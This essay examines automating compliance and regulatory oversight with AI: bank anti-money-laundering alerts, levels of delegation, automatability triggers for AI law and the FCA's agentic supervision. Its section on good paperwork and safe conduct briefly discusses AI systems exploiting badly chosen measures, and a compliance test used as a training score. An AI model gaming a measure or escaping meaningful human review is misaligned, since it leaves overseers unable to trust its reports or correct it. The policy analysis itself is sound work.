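# Automating compliance and oversight work with AI: what to delegate, and the risk of losing human control of institutions

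## What compliance and oversight work consists of

Regulation is the control of private activity through binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. Banks must know who their customers are, power stations must keep their emissions under a limit, and food companies must list their ingredients. Firms have to obey these rules and be able to prove it. Officials have to find out whether firms obeyed, and act if they did not. Much of this is desk work, such as reading, checking, recording and deciding. AI systems can now do a large part of it, and companies and public agencies have begun handing it to them.

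Compliance work is what a regulated firm does to obey a rule and to show that it has obeyed it. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) divides it into interpreting regulatory texts, keeping up with changes to them, assessing risks, summarising documents, writing reports and making disclosures. Ohm leaves out the change in conduct that a rule is meant to bring about. For example, if a legislature bans facial recognition, a police department has to dismantle its system and investigate in other ways, but Ohm does not count that as a compliance burden. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) uses a broader definition. Its compliance costs include paperwork, re-engineering a product to meet a standard, and the government's own spending on administration and enforcement. Whether AI could make compliance nearly free therefore depends on which costs are counted,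 since a system that writes reports does not reduce the cost of redesigning an engine.

The desk work alone is expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks and that financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada costs $61 billion.

Oversight work is what regulators, auditors, courts and legislatures do to check and correct those under them. Its best-known part is enforcement, which *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) defines as detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that an agency administers. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission does this for securities law, the Internal Revenue Service for tax fraud and the Environmental Protection Agency for pollution. Regulators are also subject to oversight, since a court can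 overturn their decisions and a legislature can rewrite their powers.

Compliance and oversight can involve similar work. A bank's compliance officer and a government examiner may read the same payments with similar software, but the officer works for the bank and the examiner works for the public. If both come to rely on the same AI system, the examiner's check is no longer independent of the officer's.

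### One customer's cash, from alert to courtroom

Money laundering is the passing of criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where they came from. American banks watch for it under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) and report what they find to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. FIS (2026), a company that supplies banks with software, puts the cost of the effort to US institutions at $35–40 billion a year. The procedure is set out in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share. (FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking regulators agree on common standards of inspection.)

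Suppose a shopkeeper deposits $9,000 in cash four times in ten days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people with something to hide often split a large sum into deposits just under that line. The bank's monitoring software has one filter for cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, and another for smaller sums that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. The shopkeeper's deposits match both filters, so the software raises an alert before anyone at the bank has looked at them. Managers made the human decision earlier, when they chose the filters, and they are accountable for that choice. The FFIEC expects them to document the thresholds, be able to explain them, and have someone independent test whether they work.

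An analyst reviews the alert and closes or escalates it. The analyst compares the deposits with the account's history and with what the bank knows about the shop, and may also search the press. An inheritance or the sale of a house explains many odd credits. The analyst does not have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job. Most alerts are false. FinTech Global's *AI agents cut false positives in AML monitoring* gives around 95% as the norm ("AML" is anti-money-laundering). The industry calls this the false positive rate, but in statistics that term means the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags.

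The analyst makes the decision, and the bank is responsible for it. A closed alert can leave little record for anyone to check. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued new answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, which NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, also published. According to the summary of this guidance in Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, FinCEN encourages but does not require banks to record why they did not report something, and a short statement is usually enough.

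If the analyst escalates, the findings go to a person or committee with authority to decide whether the bank files a suspicious activity report. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, which may be well after the software raised the alert. The bank must notify its board of directors of filings, but may not tell customers that it has reported them. The law also protects banks and their staff from civil suits over a report. Because the customer, who has the most reason to contest a mistaken report, never learns that it exists, any correction has to come from inside the bank or from the state.

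Later, an examiner from the bank's regulator inspects the bank. FFIEC tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for deciding whether to file a report, and to use individual decisions mainly to test that process. Examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its own procedures and chose not to file, unless the failure was significant or in bad faith. They also look at staffing, because a bank could cut its workload by making its filters less sensitive, and FFIEC warns against setting the volume of alerts to match the number of analysts. The examiner decides what to criticise, and the regulator is accountable for the inspection.

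Regulators impose penalties on the bank. TD Bank paid about $3 billion to several US authorities in October 2024, in part because it had wilfully failed to report $1.5 billion in transactions, according to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*. A much smaller Dutch case is publicly documented from the alerts to the courts. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, examined high-risk customer files at the online bank bunq and found that staff had followed up alerts too shallowly or not at all. Bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others like them. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) describes a €2.6 million penalty based on only four files.

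Bunq objected, DNB rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such matters, had already corrected DNB's reading of the law in a 2022 case involving the same bank. It upheld several breaches, including a failure to investigate where customers' money came from, but found others insufficiently substantiated, as DNB acknowledged in its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022). Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* adds that the tribunal accepted bunq's own method of screening customers. That method used AI, and DutchNews' *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) reports that the central bank had been wrong to forbid it.

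### Four levels of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system a task that a person used to do. It comes in degrees, and four are enough to place most current practice:

1. AI drafts. The system gathers material or writes text, and a person forms the judgement.
2. AI recommends. The system proposes an outcome, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
3. AI decides subject to human review. The outcome stands unless a person who checks it, before or after it takes effect, changes it.
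4. AI decides alone. No person looks at the individual case, though people may set limits in advance and study the totals afterwards.

Human review, often called a "human in the loop", can range from investigating a case afresh to clicking to approve a recommendation. An analyst who approves every recommendation within seconds is officially working at the second level, but in practice is close to the fourth.

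The first step in the chain of money-laundering checks has long been at the fourth level. A deposit that trips no filter goes through, and nobody looks at it. A machine makes that decision, though whether to call it AI depends on the software.

Practice is more mixed once there is an alert. In sanctions screening, where banks compare names with lists of people and companies they may not deal with, KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* credits AI with eliminating 80 to 90% of false alerts. FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?* also describes systems that resolve some alerts before a person steps in, which puts them at the third or fourth level. Money-laundering investigations mostly sit between the first and second. NICE Actimize's *A Step by Step Look at How Agentic AI Increases AML Investigation* (2026) describes an AI agent (a system that uses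 software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that plans the investigation, collects the data and summarises it with sources. A human analyst then weighs the findings and decides. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), the Omaha bank FNBO says that agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts.

FIS is building a similar agent with the AI company Anthropic, with BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the first users and a general release planned for the second half of 2026. FIS promises that investigators will still make every decision. These are sellers' descriptions of their own products. FIS lists cost per case, manual work saved and review time as measures for judging the agent, but not the false negative rate, which is the share of guilty cases that a check misses.

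AI's role in the report itself is mostly drafting. KPMG estimates that software already fills in 50 to 70% of report narratives, and maintains that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case. If so, that restriction covers only part of the process, because an alert that AI has closed never becomes a case.

Regulators have delegated less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked financial regulators how they used AI as of December 2024. Federal Reserve examiners used it to search a bank's examination documents, which usually number between 100 and somewhat over 1,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it to look for insider trading, and its experts reviewed each flagged trade before anyone opened an investigation. Officials told GAO that no agency let AI make decisions autonomously and that none used generative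 AI in supervision. Regulators' plans have changed since then. *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is exploring agents as a "first responder" in market monitoring. Still, inspection remains at the first two levels. Penalties and judgments are for officials and judges to decide, and AI's role there is research and drafting.

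Banks' compliance work may change soon. *Fed Joins Banking Regulators to Overhaul Financial Crime-Fighting Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a plan to rewrite what US regulators require of anti-money-laundering programmes. In June, French Hill, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout those programmes (Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026).

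An institution remains responsible for the compliance work it delegates to AI. "Machines cannot be prosecuted. They cannot be fined," the head of one compliance-software company told FinTech Global. If a bank lets an AI agent close alerts, the bank is still accountable for each closure.

### What AI agents changed

Banks have used monitoring software for years without much argument about human control. The simplest kind applies fixed rules. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash above $10,000 a day and so misses a launderer who deposits slightly less. What FFIEC calls "intelligent" systems compare customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers, and adapt as data come in. Both kinds produce alerts. People handled everything after the alert, because it meant reading documents, following a trail of evidence and writing down reasons.

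Agents can do those things too. O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to follow changes in the law, turn new requirements into internal procedures, train staff, file reports and correspond with regulators. They call this automated compliance, meaning that AI systems do compliance work cheaply and without continuous supervision. An agent cannot guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period fixed by law, and Ohm notes that rules requiring board scrutiny or public consultation need people by definition. But institutions could now delegate most of the steps in the shopkeeper's case, including the examiner's, because software can read both a bank's reasons and its numbers.

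It also became harder to tell whether the work is good. Managers can defend a $10,000 threshold, and an examiner can test it by running old transactions through it. The steps an agent takes in a case depend on what it finds, and it writes its own explanation at the end. Examiners judge a bank largely by its procedures and files, but when an agent has written the file, clear and well-sourced reasons no longer show that a competent person thought about the case.

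People who have considered how much compliance and oversight work to automate fall roughly into five camps. Ohm and others welcome automating compliance work and expect it to remove cost as an objection to regulation. Some want regulators to automate their oversight too, so that they can keep pace with the firms they supervise. Many lawyers would allow delegation only within legal limits that reserve certain decisions, or the review of them, for a person. Others would keep people in institutions even where AI does the job better, because they believe having people there keeps those institutions under human control. And some would slow AI development before deciding how much of this work to hand over.

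## The case for letting AI do compliance work

Businesses have long objected that regulation costs too much to obey. In September 2025 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicted that AI automation would bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm calls this "compliance zero" and thinks it should please both small firms and supporters of strict rules, who seldom agree. Small firms could hire cheap AI-run consultancies for help that only large companies can afford today, and supporters of strict rules could stop defending them against complaints about red tape. Lawmakers would still have to argue about whether a rule solves a real problem, and Ohm expects many proposals to fail that test.

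The prediction covers only the desk work, which Ohm places at the simpler end of what lawyers do. American law schools teach it in one-year degrees, often online, to students who do not need to pass the bar exam, while a lawyer's degree takes three years. Evidence that AI can do legal work should therefore apply even more strongly to compliance. Ohm cites randomised experiments in which law students did typical legal tasks with and without AI tools. The tools made them faster and improved most of the work. Ohm also cites reports that Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Neither shows how much compliance departments would save, because the experiments timed students and Meta's figure is only a share of assessments.

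Ohm's main example is the EU's AI Act, which critics have called cripplingly burdensome. A team of lawyers would need weeks to work out how the requirements of this novel-length law fit together, but a language model can summarise it in seconds. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, companies must record what the system is for, how they developed it and how its parts fit together, which involves gathering and condensing text. They must assess whether their training data are sufficient and suitable, and check for bias, which is data analysis. They must also write instructions for the businesses that use the system. The Act requires companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and many have done that with training videos, which AI can now generate. Its cybersecurity duties involve reading and repairing code. Ohm admits that AI can do only part of the cybersecurity work, but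 concludes that software can partly or entirely automate every duty in the Act.

"Partly or entirely" covers a wide range. An AI system's report that a company's training data are biased may cost almost nothing to produce, but the company still has to find better data and retrain the model, an expense Ohm's definition excludes. Ohm also concedes that a language model cannot fix vague or contradictory provisions, and a firm may most need a lawyer when it is unsure whether the Act covers its product at all.

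Ohm replies to readers who think language models make too many mistakes for this work that, if they are right, they have a stronger reason to regulate AI, because a technology that cannot manage routine paperwork will do harm elsewhere. This answers the objection for laws about AI, but not for the rules that banks or food companies must follow, because those companies would still be paying people to comply if the models couldn't do the work.

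### A photograph in Hamburg

Ohm's other example is a German lawsuit. LAION, a non-profit association, publishes a free list of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. While building the list in 2021, LAION downloaded images to check that the descriptions matched. One was a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock photo agency's website, and he sued LAION for copyright infringement.

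German law allows such copying for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of works to find patterns, unless the owner has opted out. The opt-out for online works must be machine-readable. The agency had opted out with an ordinary sentence banning automated programs from its site. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court suggested that prose could be machine-readable now that language models can understand it. The judges thought it would be inconsistent to let companies build such models under the exception without requiring them to use existing models to read the opt-outs. Ohm sees this as a court recognising that AI could do a compliance task that once needed a human reader.

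The case now offers weaker support. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the trial court decided the case on a separate exception for scientific research and raised the point about language models only in passing. In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against Kneschke on that point. It held that an opt-out counts only if software could interpret it and act on it automatically with the technology available at the time of the copying. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the federal court's announcement, adds that Kneschke had not shown that software could read the agency's sentence in late 2021. The sentence did not mention data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered it.

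The appeal ruling does not settle what counts as machine-readable today, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would rule the same way on copying done in 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). Its decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

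If the federal court keeps the appeal court's test, better AI will make this task both cheaper and compulsory. A company that could ignore an opt-out written in prose in 2021 might now have to read the terms of every website it copies from. Where the law requires firms to do whatever current technology allows, they spend some of the savings on new duties.

### Which costs would fall

Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, share Ohm's forecast but make more modest claims about it. O'Keefe worries more that governments will regulate AI too late, while Frazier worries more that they will regulate it too early. Their paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, is mainly about laws that would make AI developers test and secure their systems. AI can do much of that work. It can attack another AI system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming),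 run safety tests, watch for intrusions and help explain how a model reaches its decisions. Some training methods already use feedback from AI where earlier methods needed feedback from people.

AI would not lower the cost of physical work, fixed waiting periods, or work that a rule requires a human to do. Developers still use human red-teamers, for example, and a law could require them. O'Keefe and Frazier's example of a waiting period is an "adaptation buffer", perhaps six months in which a developer may not distribute the weights of its newest model. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) O'Keefe has since suggested that AI might let people learn in three months what would otherwise take six, so lawmakers could then set a shorter wait.

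O'Keefe and Frazier expect these leftover costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also raise a timing problem that Ohm mostly passes over. Even if compliance will be free one day, a firm that has to comply this year still has to pay for it.

The possible saving depends heavily on the kind of cost, as the figures in their paper show. The figure of 1.34% of labour costs comes from a 2022 working paper on American firms by the economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang. If AI did all of the regulatory tasks for free, the average firm would save that much, plus whatever it pays outside advisers, which is worthwhile but hardly transformative. The $61 billion for financial-crime compliance comes from a February 2024 press release by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and gains if the problem looks large. California's estimate of $55 billion for the initial cost of complying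 with its privacy law is a forecast from 2019.

The paper's other figures include a lot of work that AI cannot do at a desk. A 2017 review of reactor costs estimated that nuclear quality rules add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. AI could write the inspection records, but somebody would still have to test the concrete. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that an average federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days (about 4.6 years) and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. A 2022 working paper found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. Cheaper paperwork might have saved some of them, but not those that made their money from data they could no longer collect.

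Small firms have the most to gain from letting AI do compliance work. Frazier estimates that a start-up pays outside lawyers about $5,000 to update a privacy policy, from an operating budget that averages around $55,000 a month. The same expense would be negligible for a company like Google.

There is less evidence that AI has already cut compliance costs than that those costs are high. O'Keefe and Frazier cite compliance professionals who report benefits from AI and the many companies selling compliance tools, but they advise scepticism about the sellers' claims. Their best precedent, which comes from outside AI, is the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on power-station emissions. Complying with it turned out to be much cheaper than first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. Technology can lower costs after a legislature has acted, but O'Keefe and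 Frazier consider it risky to impose an expensive rule in the hope that its cost will fall.

### Compliance that never stops

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, doubt that any number of people could do the compliance work for AI systems. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers change it so often that the version a human assessor examined no longer exists by the time the assessment is finished. They see this as a bigger problem than cost, though they cite high estimates for the AI Act: up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system (from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal) and up to €400,000 for some types of system (from 2024).

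They propose two programs that run for as long as the AI system does. The first, the Inspector, checks the system against the law. For example, if it finds a training dataset with more errors than the AI Act permits, it passes the name of the dataset and the provision to the second program, the Mechanic. The Mechanic cleans the data, retrains the model if necessary and calls the Inspector again. The two repeat this until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. If they keep repeating without resolving the problem, a controlling program can pause the whole AI system.

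This idea is more ambitious than Ohm's because the Mechanic changes the product, not just the documents about it. It also gives people a smaller role. Marino and Lane want repairs to go live without a human tester, since waiting for one would lose much of the speed that justifies the design. They suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic, which would keep an outside check.

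Marino and Lane have published only a specification and a plan for testing such programs. Existing tools examine either a system's documents or its models and data, and they want an Inspector that examines all three. Developers often cannot verify what outside suppliers tell them about a model. Some of the AI Act's requirements depend on unsolved research problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, and experts have no agreed way to measure bias. Marino and Lane also accept that a program that answers yes or no is worth less if compliance has real grey areas, and lawyers would say that it has many.

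### Rules that wait for the tool

O'Keefe and Frazier propose dealing with the timing problem through an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do the compliance work well and below a set cost. They present it as a trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it for now agree in advance to accept it once compliance costs have fallen. Laws that start on some future event already exist and are called sunrise clauses. Some American states, for instance, will not create a new occupational licence until a study has shown a need for it.

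Laws usually spare small AI firms by regulating only models trained with a very large amount of computing. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶, which cost roughly $100 million when experts proposed that threshold in 2023. Firms with that much to spend can afford lawyers. But computing gets cheaper, and newer "reasoning" models can make up for less training by working longer on each answer, so the threshold is becoming a worse measure of both a firm's wealth and a model's abilities. The threshold also doesn't limit what compliance costs the firms above it, whereas a trigger would cap the cost for everyone.

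*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* imagines a law against exporting the weights of dangerous models without permission. The law covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that seriously help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Serious help means raising the person's chance of success by 50%, or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet. Measuring how much a model helps now takes extensive tests by human experts, which large developers can afford but smaller ones may not be able to.

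Congress would pass the law, but it would not yet bind anyone. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system met four conditions:

1. It can tell whether the law covers a given model.
2. Its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each no higher than 1%.
3. Every firm subject to the law can buy it on fair and equal terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
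4. It produces a summary that a person can easily understand and review.

The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. Once the law passed, companies would know that a market for such a tool was coming and would have a reason to build it. O'Keefe and Frazier also want governments and donors to help by paying for datasets, subsidising computing or promising in advance to buy a working tool.

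Even with a 1% error rate, a large share of a tool's flags can be false if the law covers few of the models tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers test 1,000 models and the law covers 10 of them. A tool that only just meets the standard would correctly flag 99% of the 10 and wrongly flag 1% of the other 990. Each group would produce 9.9 flags on average, so half of all flags would be false. If the law covered only one of the 1,000 models, about ten in every eleven flags would be false. If it covered 100, about one in twelve would be. The clause does not control how rare covered models are, so the share of false flags can be low or high even when a tool meets the standard.

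False alarms are tolerable here because experts can recheck 20 flagged models far more easily than 1,000. At $10,000 each, the 1,000 tests would cost $10 million, or about $1 million for every dangerous model found, which is cheap if the alternative is an epidemic. Misses matter more because one covered model in a hundred would pass as harmless, and the human review in the fourth condition might never reach it if reviewers looked only at flagged models.

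The Secretary would also have trouble confirming that the tool meets the standard. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss. Waiting for that many to exist before the law takes effect would be dangerous. Testers could build them instead, which carries its own risk, or the Secretary could accept weaker proof. Whether AI checkers are reliable enough in practice is a larger question, but the guarantee this clause requires would be hardest to give early on, when the law might do the most good.

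### Legal benefits for firms that use approved tools

If officials can identify a tool good enough to trigger a law, they can also reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier propose several rewards. The mildest is fewer or less intrusive inspections. A stronger one is a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning a court or agency assumes the firm obeyed the law unless someone proves otherwise. The strongest would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. The AI Act similarly lets companies rely on approved codes of practice to show that they have met certain duties.

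Firms would lose the protection if they fed the tool incomplete or misleading information or manipulated its verdict. Regulators would have to be confident that the tool makes products safer in real use. O'Keefe and Frazier also want several competing suppliers, since a single supplier could charge enough to cancel out the saving.

The three rewards have very different consequences when the tool is wrong. If the reward is a lighter inspection, an official can still find the fault later. If it is a presumption, an injured person can rebut it. If it is conclusive evidence, the injured person has no negligence claim, even if the tool missed something a careful engineer would have seen. The firm would also have much less reason to employ such an engineer.

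### When the danger comes before the tool

A trigger deliberately delays regulation until AI can automate compliance, and the harm could come first. O'Keefe and Frazier respond, in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to do the worst harm. They limit this argument to risks that grow with a model's general abilities, and their own sample law may not fall within that limit. A model trained narrowly on biology might help someone make a pathogen without being able to do office work. A general model could also become dangerous well before anyone had built and proved a reliable test for that danger. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that some risks may arise before the compliance tools exist.

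Politics could add further delay, because the sample clause doesn't oblige the Secretary of Commerce to make the determination. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that an administration hostile to regulation could put it off far longer than Congress intended. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised the concern that companies might also be slow to build a tool whose completion would trigger a law regulating them. O'Keefe answered that an agreement among AI companies to hold back would probably break antitrust law, and that outsiders could build the tool on top of existing models, including open ones that nobody can withdraw. This seems right for a tool that compiles reports, but a test of whether a model helps users with pathogens needs rare expertise and sensitive data,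 and far fewer outsiders could build one.

Rozenshtein also asked why lawmakers should not just name a date. California has ordered carmakers to cut emissions before the technology existed and left them to find a way. Frazier granted that a trigger tends to cause delay and suggested combining it with a date, so that the law would take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no tool had appeared. That would solve the problem of the reluctant Secretary, but it would give up the guarantee that no firm ever pays more than the cap, which was the part of the bargain meant for opponents of regulation. O'Keefe defended the trigger on the grounds that legislatures usually do nothing, and that a binding promise to regulate on a stated condition is better than a vague intention to come back to the subject.

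### Good paperwork and safe conduct

Making compliance filings cheaper does not make companies behave safely. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the largest AI companies can already afford their compliance departments, so they may object to what a rule forbids. O'Keefe welcomed this, because if AI removes the argument about administrative cost, legislators can focus on whether the rule is worth having.

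Better filing may still do some good, because many rules work by making firms disclose information. O'Keefe and Frazier observe that firms commonly submit wrong or outdated data and that agencies lack the resources to pursue them. An AI system that draws figures directly from a company's records could make its filings more accurate and current, but it could also produce polished reports for a company whose conduct had not changed.

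A company may also learn to satisfy the test and neglect its purpose. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Frazier told Rozenshtein that the worry did not apply, because firms would carry on as before while AI did their compliance in the background, with no reward for scoring well. But the paper proposes rewards, from lighter inspections to immunity from negligence suits, and a firm that could gain those by passing a test has good reason to aim at the test. O'Keefe was more cautious, saying that AI systems may exploit a badly chosen measure more aggressively than people would. Choosing good measures remains legislators' job, O'Keefe said, perhaps with AI's help in spotting weak ones while a rule is in draft.

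Under the sample law, using the test as a training target could be deadly, because a tool that measures how much a model helps with engineering a pathogen could also guide someone who wants to build such a model. Developers often train AI by scoring its attempts and reinforcing whatever scores well, and a malicious developer could use the official tool to supply the scores. O'Keefe and Frazier raise this danger in a footnote but don't solve it. Their third condition makes it worse by requiring the tool to be widely available and cheap. At $10,000 a test, a thousand rounds of scoring would cost $10 million, which is some obstacle, but any fall in price would help malicious developers as well as honest ones. A government could keep the tool on its own computers, check who was using it and limit how often each firm could submit a model.

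### Rules that only machines can follow

Ohm gives one of the more serious warnings about compliance zero. Lawmakers now have a reason to keep rules simple, because complicated ones are expensive to follow and businesses complain loudly about them. If AI could follow any rule at almost no cost, that pressure would weaken. Ohm fears that laws would become too complex for people to understand, that companies would rely on AI systems to work through them, and that the complexity would create new openings for fraud and unfair competition. Ohm recommends that legislators keep writing rules that people can read and explain, even when they no longer have to.

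Ohm offers no mechanism to make them do so. O'Keefe and Frazier's advice may have the opposite effect, since they suggest that advocates should favour policies that are easier to automate. Lawmakers who followed it would prefer requirements that software can measure to duties such as consulting the public or having a board debate a risk, which take time because they make people think. A manager who cannot understand a rule cannot tell whether the company's AI has applied it correctly. An inspector would have the same problem and would need AI as well.

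## The case for regulators using AI in oversight

Inspectors may need AI even if legislators keep the rules readable, because the firms they inspect already use it. A bank whose AI agents close thousands of alerts a night could make more decisions than a team of examiners has time to read. Advocates of automating regulators' work argue that hiring cannot close this gap, and that regulators without AI will understand less and less of what they oversee. Karanicolas writes that better tools "may be necessary" for American agencies as the firms they regulate become more sophisticated.

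More money would fix a shortage of inspectors, but however many inspectors a regulator hired, they could not read through a day's trading in a large financial market before the next day began.

### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has both problems. It regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 financial firms, according to PYMNTS. The government also intends to make it the anti-money-laundering supervisor for lawyers, accountants and companies that set up trusts and other companies, a job that about two dozen professional bodies do now. In its annual work programme, the FCA (2026) estimates that this would add about 60,000 firms, which would nearly triple the total.

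PYMNTS concludes that staff alone cannot cover such a jump. That is probably right, but the shortage is partly a choice. Staff account for about two-thirds of the FCA's costs, and the FCA says it kept its budgeted headcount flat this year to hold the rise in minimum and flat-rate fees to 1%. Firms pay those fees, and the FCA could charge them more.

More money would do less to help regulators keep pace. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech to an industry audience in June, the FCA's chief executive said that legislation "will never keep up" with technology (Rathi, 2026). Buy-now-pay-later lending, for instance, took about six years to come under the FCA's authority. Rathi cited studies suggesting that more than 80% of financial firms are adopting AI, and he expects the next systems to carry out transactions as well as advise on them.

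The FCA's most ambitious project is in wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade. The "first responder" agents it is exploring would help its staff find market abuse, such as insider trading, in data sets that run to a billion rows a day. Rathi wants supervisors to apply their own judgement alongside the agents, but did not explain whether an agent would only raise alarms or could also dismiss the ones it considered false. If it could dismiss them, staff might never look at the trades that triggered them.

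Work on using AI for paperwork is further along. FCA staff are building an AI tool for authorisations, the decisions on whether a firm may enter the market. After successful tests, the FCA is also starting to use generative AI across authorisations and supervision to review documents that firms send in. It promises that its people will remain "at the heart of decision-making". Separately, it is testing automatic data feeds from firms, which could replace some reports that people now compile by hand.

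The FCA has not yet shown that any of this improves its decisions. It reported deciding 99% of applications within the legal deadlines, but that was before the rollout. It has also set itself shorter voluntary targets, but a tool could help it meet those while letting more unfit firms through.

### What the Mills Review would add

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing regulator, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents do much of the work leading up to a supervisor's decision. Mills uses a five-step scale that resembles the four levels of delegation. At the fourth step, "approver", the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the fifth, "observer", the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while a person watches the results.

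Mills would let the FCA go only as far as the approver step. Agents would sort what firms submit, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and keep a log of unresolved issues. They could also prepare supervisory actions for a supervisor to sign off. Staff would still make the key decisions, including whether to intervene or take enforcement action. They would also deal with firms themselves, except when a firm's agent exchanges information with the FCA's agent.

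Although people would formally make the decisions based on AI recommendations, Mills also wants the FCA to automate "routine, lower-risk processes" and have agents escalate anything unusual. Supervisors could then judge only the cases that agents escalate. No person would review the rest, just as no one reviews a bank deposit that a filter doesn't flag, so the FCA would need to check samples of what its agents let through.

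Mills makes a stronger argument for using AI to find harms that no single firm can see. Suppose 20 lenders use the same credit model, and an update makes it slightly more likely to turn down applicants from one region. Each lender notices a few extra refusals and ignores them. A regulator that receives data from all 20 could see the pattern within days. Sending more inspectors to each lender would not help much, because the evidence is in the combined data.

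Mills accepts that this kind of monitoring has drawbacks. Firms would have to supply well-structured data promptly, which large banks can do more easily than small brokers. The FCA would also have to decide how big a discrepancy must be before it matters, or constant monitoring could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks. The recommendation does not bind the FCA, but according to Deloitte, the regulator indicated at the review's launch that it expects to move towards the model.

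### What other agencies have tried

American agencies have used AI for longer, mostly to decide what officials should examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to flag suspicious company filings and trades. The Environmental Protection Agency is experimenting with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. Karanicolas, who describes both uses, wants agencies to evaluate their pilots honestly and retire the systems that do not work.

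Choosing which sites to inspect would be one of the easier uses of AI to evaluate. An agency could send inspectors to some sites chosen by the software and others picked at random, then compare how many violations they found in each group. The random visits would also show what sorts of violations the software misses, which the agency can't learn by visiting only the sites the software flags.

Governments have also started using AI to write and repeal rules. Ohio used an AI tool to find redundant parts of its state code. Senator Jon Husted estimates that the tool saves $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade, according to Government Executive (2025). Husted has an interest in a high estimate, since he is promoting a bill he wrote to bring the idea to federal agencies. The hours equal the work of about three full-time employees. Their time would have to be worth roughly $760 an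 hour to account for the $44 million, so most of the money must come from some other saving.

For years, federal agencies have used software to sort the thousands of public comments that some proposed rules attract. Contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject, as Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

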